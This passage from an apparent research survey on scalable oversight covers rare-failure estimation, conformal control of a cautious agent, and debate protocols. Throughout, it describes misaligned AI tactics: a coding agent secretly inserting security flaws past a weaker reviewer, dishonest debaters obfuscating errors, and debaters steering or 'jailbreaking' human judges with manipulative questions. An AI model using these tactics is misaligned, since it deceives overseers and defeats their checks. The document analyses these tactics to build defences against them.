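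In their experiments, this *importance sampling* matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also found that one answer per question gives a poor picture of a model's safety. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but the model gave a harmful answer to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. The method requires access to the model's weights. It also relies on another model to judge which replies are harmful, so it can miss failures that the judge doesn't recognise.

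Liu and colleagues sample from the original model but pause it partway through its replies. They make extra copies of the unfinished replies that seem headed towards harm, drop some of the others, and adjust how much each remaining reply counts to compensate. Say there are 100 unfinished replies, each representing 1% of the probability, and one looks dangerous. They might replace it with 50 copies that each represent 0.02%. If 10 of those copies end harmfully, the estimate is 0.2%, whereas finishing the original reply once would have given either 0 or 1%. The estimate is correct on average even if they misjudge which replies look dangerous, but a method that is correct on average can still return zero in most runs.

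Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several estimators on small language models, using outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ that earlier researchers had measured with about 4 billion samples. Methods that searched for inputs leading to the output often found none and returned zero for the rarest cases. A method that recombined the model's internal activations tended to overestimate, while Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer on average but varied more from case to case. They concluded that the best choice depends on how harmful an underestimate would be. For a tree that one bad node can spoil, an overestimate is much safer than a false zero.

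Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes another approach, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, 10⁸ clean checks in a tree of 10¹² nodes would settle only the nodes checked and leave the estimate for the other 99.99% unchanged. That estimate would have to come from analysing how the model works. Analysing the model in small, harmless parts isn't enough, because the danger may lie in how the parts interact. The researchers therefore look for parts that also can't combine to cause harm. This is a useful standard for sub-questions too, since two reasonable ones combined to take over a user's week in section 3.

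Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show that such an analysis can work in a simple case. They calculate how the distribution of inputs changes from one layer of a neural network to the next, instead of running individual inputs through it. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their average error was under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000. Sampling with that much computation is less accurate at such low probabilities than guessing zero. But the networks had random weights, and the researchers expect that analyzing trained networks will require knowing how training shaped them. The inputs also followed a known formula, and nobody has a formula for the questions that will come up in a tree.

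### Keeping failures to a target rate

A system can also adjust its caution as it learns of failures, so that its guarantee doesn't depend on test questions resembling later ones. *Conformal* methods use observed errors to set a threshold that keeps the system's long-run error rate near a target. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies this to an AI agent with several weaker overseers.

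The agent proposes actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing. The overseers score every action, and the system chooses the one with the highest value of

U − λΔ,

where U is the agent's own rating of the action, Δ is how much the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default, and λ sets the level of caution. After each action the system adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, α is the target failure rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 1%, one failure raises λ by as much as 99 safe actions lower it.

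The average failure rate after t actions is then at most α plus a term proportional to 1/t. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, a guarantee that a random sample can't provide.

Overman and Bayati tested the system on 300 programming tasks. For each task, a coding agent wrote three solutions, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model reviewed the code in ten calls. With a target of 1%, the system accepted a flawed solution 1.3% of the time, and with a target of 5%, 5.0% of the time. At the 5% target, however, the system solved only 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% for always choosing the default solution and 29.0% for always choosing the most thorough one.

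The guarantee requires a default that is always safe and a reliable report of each failure, although it still holds with some noise and delay. In a tree of sub-questions, the default might be to leave a question unanswered. Reliable reports are harder to get because a corrupted evaluator may hide what happened.

Overman and Bayati also say the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The system becomes slightly less cautious after every safe action, and only a failure makes it more cautious. It can therefore control mistakes that people notice and can tolerate more than once, but it may not detect a question that turns evaluators against their task until one of them has read it.

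## Letting an opponent choose which sub-question to check

A random sample can easily miss a single bad node. In debate, an AI that gains by exposing mistakes chooses the node instead. As in section 1, Alice splits her answer into sub-claims and Bob contests one of them. They repeat this with the contested claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. If every claim has q sub-claims and the tree has d levels, a person would have to judge qᵈ leaves to check the whole tree, but only one in a debate.

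When they argued about the primes below 64, Bob knew at each step which half contained the mistake, but a real debater may not always know. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they proved what it could achieve with debaters who have unlimited computing power and so can always find the half with the mistake.

### Knowing that there is a mistake but not where

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into a hundred ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to pick it reliably he would have to be able to factor the number, and widely used encryption depends on how hard that is. *Avoiding Obfuscation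 with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can, with little effort, split an easy question into sub-questions that nobody can answer.

If Bob has to guess, his chance of following a single mistake all the way down is 1/qᵈ. With two sub-claims at each split and 40 levels, that is about one in a trillion, which is no better than picking a leaf at random.

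The problem also arose when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with a long argument whose steps all looked plausible, and an equally expert opponent couldn't find the bad step. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. Insisting that there was a mistake somewhere didn't help the honest debater, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument.

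Amplification has the same weakness. If a tree contains questions the model can't answer, the root answer may be wrong, and nobody can reliably tell the tree from a good one without unpacking it.

### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to make Alice write down every step before Bob objects, so she can't keep splitting a claim to hide the mistake. Bob then points to one step, and a person judges only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater can then win with little more computation than it takes to carry out the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

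People may disagree about a step, so Alice states how likely they are to give each answer. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

This works well only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small changes in how people answer. A computation has sensitivity K if shifting the probabilities of all the answers by up to one percentage point shifts the probability of the conclusion by less than K points. The number of human answers needed grows with K² and can be very large even when K is small. With K = 1, the published protocol tests Alice's figure to within about 0.17 percentage points, which requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question.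 A practical version would presumably use a rougher test.

The main drawback is that someone has to write out the whole argument. The original hope for debate was that two AIs could explore an argument tree too large for anyone to write out, which isn't possible in this version.

### Letting Bob be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper, returns to splitting claims but doesn't require Bob to find the mistake. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. At each level:

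1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
4. A program draws a set of true-or-false answers from those probabilities and works out what they imply about the current claim. If Alice predicted the direction of Bob's error correctly, she can expect to gain points from him.
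5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat the process with it.

At the last level, a person's answer replaces the program's draw.

Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a mistake in the same way at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice gains in proportion to the error she can identify, so she gains very little by hiding mistakes from both debaters.

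But Bob can also use doubt against a correct argument. If a conclusion needs 99 independent steps and Bob gives each a 99% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being right. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if every sub-claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, where ρ is the stability limit. Alice may lose with a correct argument that exceeds this limit. That makes the method less useful but not less safe, because an honest Bob can still beat false arguments.

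Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do this with computing power comparable to Alice's, but the guarantee has three weaknesses. First, it holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one. Second, Bob's computation may have to grow with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and 10⁸⁹ for 99. Third, the proof constructs Bob using the true answers, so nobody can carry out the construction. The proof shows that a good Bob exists for each Alice, but training would have to find him.

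The first version of the proof was also wrong, because it defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, then wrote a new protocol with Brown-Cohen.

### How sensitive an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new protocol in which Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. If Bob then shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues from there. Because he picks at random, he doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false.

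Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is sound because most published papers on it support it, and she claims that two-thirds of them do. If most of the papers don't support it, she has described at least a sixth of all the papers falsely. Bob picks a paper at random from the two-thirds, so his chance of picking one she described falsely is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1/4. The sensitivity of this argument is the inverse of that chance, ρ = 4.

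Not every argument is a majority vote, so the general definition uses *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims whose answers would reverse the conclusion if they were all reversed. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then

ρ = the smallest possible value of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q,

and Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, which gives Bob at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.

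With 99 papers, the result depends heavily on how many Alice counts in her favour. The last column assumes that the argument has the same structure at each of three levels:

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Papers that must be wrong to overturn it | ρ | Debates needed for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 22 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 174 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 2,300 |
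| 50 | 1 | 50 | 374,000 |

In the bottom row, a single bad paper overturns the conclusion, so Bob would have to check all 50. If the conclusion of a proof depends on all 99 of its steps, ρ is 99 and the protocol saves nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that software could check mathematical sub-claims, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Bob's chances multiply from level to level, so a debate with d levels catches a false root answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Take q = 99, ρ = 4 and d = 3. The tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves, but each debate has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of catching the lie. About 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it, and a person judges one leaf in each. For the chance of missing a lie to shrink as questions get longer, the number of debates has to grow roughly as ρᵈ log n, where n is the length of the question.

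Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. However a checker spreads its questions over the leaves, there is some set of leaves that it is unlikely to check and whose answers, if changed, would reverse the root answer. To be right 95% of the time, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ answers, or 58 in this example. This holds even if it can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help, provided every leaf is a different question.

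This result is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it covers each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Alice still has to know the answers to her sub-claims and find an argument with low sensitivity. Because Bob no longer has to look for the mistake, he has a much easier job and much less influence than in the original debate.

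### When people are wrong about some questions

In these protocols, the person's answer to the last question decides the debate, so a wrong answer can make the honest debater lose. The 2023 paper left open how to handle a person who is wrong about some set of questions. Geoffrey Irving, then at UK AISI, proposed a partial solution for the case where people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones.

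Irving lets Bob replace some human answers. Bob first chooses a rule that marks certain questions as unreliable. The rule may mark at most a share ε of questions, weighted by how often they come up. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, Bob can substitute any answer he likes. If people are wrong about no more than that share, Bob can correct every mistake, so Alice can't win by relying on one.

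Suppose 1,000 questions come up equally often and ε is 1%, so Bob may replace ten answers. If Alice's conclusion rests on a majority of 25 answers and 20 support it, Bob can overturn it by changing eight. If all 25 support it, he would need to change 13, which is over his limit, so Alice wins. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her answer holds no matter which ε share of the answers is wrong. Irving wasn't sure how much of this applies to debaters with limited computing power.

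A rule that covers every possible question would be far too large to write down. Irving therefore saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the root question is known. To check whether the rule marks a question, the system asks a copy of Cliff with no memory of earlier questions. It also tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. This approach is weak because Cliff has to predict, before the debate begins, which answers will matter.

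Wei Dai, the critic of meta-execution in section 4, asked how to set ε, given how hard it is to measure human error (section 7). Irving suggested comparing people with larger teams. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little, though he admitted that this "isn't amazing". This second method finds the highest error rate the system can allow for while still making progress, which may be lower than the rate at which people are wrong.

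Dai also asked what kinds of argument could survive such a rule, and offered a pessimistic analogy. The analogy replaces the person with an oracle that always gives the right answer about whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice claims that a certain program stops but can't prove it, so she needs the oracle's answers about that program and closely related ones. These programs are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can replace every answer she needs and stay well within his limit, which means Alice loses even though the oracle is never wrong.

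Something similar could happen with people. If only 50 of a million equally common questions concern a particular alloy, a limit of 1% lets Bob replace 10,000 answers, including all 50. Dai assumed that Bob chooses his rule after seeing the root question, and the version with Cliff works this way. Counting ε over the questions the debaters ask would make this harder for Bob, but then the builder has to assume that people are rarely wrong about questions chosen by trained debaters, which is hard to justify (section 7).

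As a fallback, Irving suggests that debate might at least reveal when a question lies outside the range where human judgement is reliable. Even before they had a better theory, physicists knew roughly the speeds and distances at which tests had supported Newton's laws. A system that could similarly identify the limits of reliable human judgement might decline to answer questions beyond them, which is acceptable only if nobody urgently needs the answers.

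### Checking answers without an opponent

A computation that tolerates some wrong answers may not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, assume that the result stays the same if up to a share ε of the answers are wrong. A single AI carries out the computation and records every question with the answer it expects people to give. It then commits to the record with a short cryptographic fingerprint, as the servers in section 6 do, and proves that these answers lead to the claimed result. Someone picks about 2/ε entries at random and asks people those questions.

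If ε is 1%, this means 200 questions. A record with more than 1% wrong answers would have at most about a 13% chance of passing, and repeating the check reduces that. No such method can work for every computation, because if one wrong answer could change the result, someone would have to check every answer.

Chen and colleagues count errors only among the questions that the computation asks, so the trick in Dai's analogy doesn't work here. They suggest making a computation tolerant of errors by rewording questions or by taking the majority answer from several people. As in section 2, a majority vote won't help with shared errors or attacks.

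*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for mistakes by the person checking. In its example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks requirements such as whether a speaker has to be in two places at once. Each check that passes adds a fixed amount of evidence. The organiser rejects the schedule if one check fails, and accepts it only when the evidence reaches a preset level.

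When the organiser follows up on suspicious answers, the model's answers influence which questions come next, so the model might steer the organiser away from the conflict. To prevent this, the organiser can draw some checks at random from the full list of requirements, with a probability set before each round. Only these random checks have to be able to expose a false claim, so the other questions can follow the conversation.

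Suppose there are 20 requirements, the organiser carries out 99.9% of checks correctly, and the chance of accepting a false claim must be at most 5%. If all the checks are random, the organiser needs 59 passes. If half are follow-up questions that may be useless, it needs 119. Each extra check gives the organiser another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. If the model always answers well, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is 94% with 59 checks and 89% with 119. If the organiser carries out only 99% of checks correctly, that chance falls to 55%, even when all the checks are random.

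Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure with one language model questioning another. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. No people took part, so the tests don't show how reliably a person would do the checks.

### Whether a weak judge makes use of a critic

All this theory assumes that the judge properly weighs what the debaters show. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with models as judges, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles whose answers software could check. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debate condition, another copy of the strong model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right.

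They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. The table shows how much the score rose when the judge also heard from a critic, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves:

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with a critic |
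|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance, and a simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges became 7.3 to 10.0 points less likely to accept a wrong answer. That matters if the verdicts are used for training, because rewarding wrong answers teaches a model to produce more of them.

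Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view without testing it. Because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together in these two, the experiment can't show how much each condition matters.

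In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who heard only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who heard the full debate, so further rounds of argument made almost no difference. This suggests that much of debate's practical value may come from a single independent criticism. It doesn't refute the theory, because the judge could see the whole answer and nobody had to search a large tree.

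The critic was free to agree with a correct answer, and neither model was trying to manipulate the judge. The results are therefore evidence about how judges use honest help, but they provide little evidence about how judges would cope with an attack.

### Where an opponent can lead the evaluator

The guarantees for debate limit how often a dishonest debater wins, but not what that debater can get a person to read during the debate. A dishonest Bob who is certain to lose can still contest whichever branch leads to the most harmful question in the tree. If Alice is dishonest, she can write that question herself. As with the malicious predictor in section 6, the builder has to consider the worst leaf the debaters can reach, not the average one.

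The protocols differ in how they model people and in who decides which question a person sees:

| Protocol | Model of the person | Who chooses the question |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | A function whose answers vary at random, independently each time | Bob |
| Prover-estimator debate | A function with one fixed answer to each question | Alice |
| Li and colleagues' debate | A function with one fixed answer to each question | Bob, with set probabilities if he is honest |
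| Irving's rule for errors | A function with varying answers, wrong on at most a share ε of questions | The debaters |
| Chen and colleagues' proof | A function with one fixed answer to each question | A random draw |
| Zhang and colleagues' review | A reviewer who carries out each check correctly with at least a set probability, whatever came before | The reviewer, partly at random |

None of these models includes a person who changes after reading a question. In the first five, someone who has just read a manipulative argument will answer the next question as before. Zhang and colleagues come closest to dropping this assumption, because their reviewer can make mistakes. But their guarantee requires the probability of a correct check to stay above a minimum after every possible conversation, including one designed to confuse the reviewer. If a single message can turn the reviewer against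 the task, no useful minimum exists and the guarantee does not apply.

Most of these protocols treat human answers as the standard of truth, which creates another problem. If an unsafe question makes everyone who reads it answer "yes", then "yes" is correct by definition, and an honest debater has to predict and defend that answer. Irving's rule is the exception, because Bob can replace the answer if he has marked the question and isn't over his limit.

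The same rule could also protect the person. If Bob is going to replace an answer, nobody needs to ask the question, so an honest Bob could keep the person from seeing an unsafe question. A dishonest Bob would leave it unmarked, so this protection depends on knowing which debater is honest, which the debate is meant to determine.

Taking the choice away from the debaters seems more promising. Li and colleagues' proof requires certain probabilities for each sub-claim but doesn't require Bob to make the draw, so a program could do it. Suppose one of the 970,299 leaves is unsafe and lies under claims that Alice says are true, and she claims support from 66 of the 99 papers at every level. If Bob is dishonest and chooses the path himself, he can lead a person to that leaf in the first debate. If a program draws the path, the chance of reaching the leaf is 1 in 287,496 (66³) per debate, or about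 0.07% over 190 debates. Chen and colleagues' random draw has a similar effect. If a person checks 200 of a million recorded questions, the chance of seeing any particular one is 0.02%.

This protects people only when unsafe questions are rare. If Alice writes the sub-claims and is dishonest, she could put the same manipulative text in all of them, so every path would lead to it. Dai has suggested that a debater might "jailbreak" a human judge with an unfamiliar input, much as users get language models to ignore their rules. Random choice does not prevent this if the debaters can write whatever they like.

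The figure of 190 debates holds only if each debate is a fresh chance to expose the lie. If one person judges them all and reads an unsafe question in the twelfth, the remaining 178 verdicts may be worthless. Using a different person for each debate, or a model that restarts with no memory, would limit the damage to one verdict as long as most of the paths are safe.
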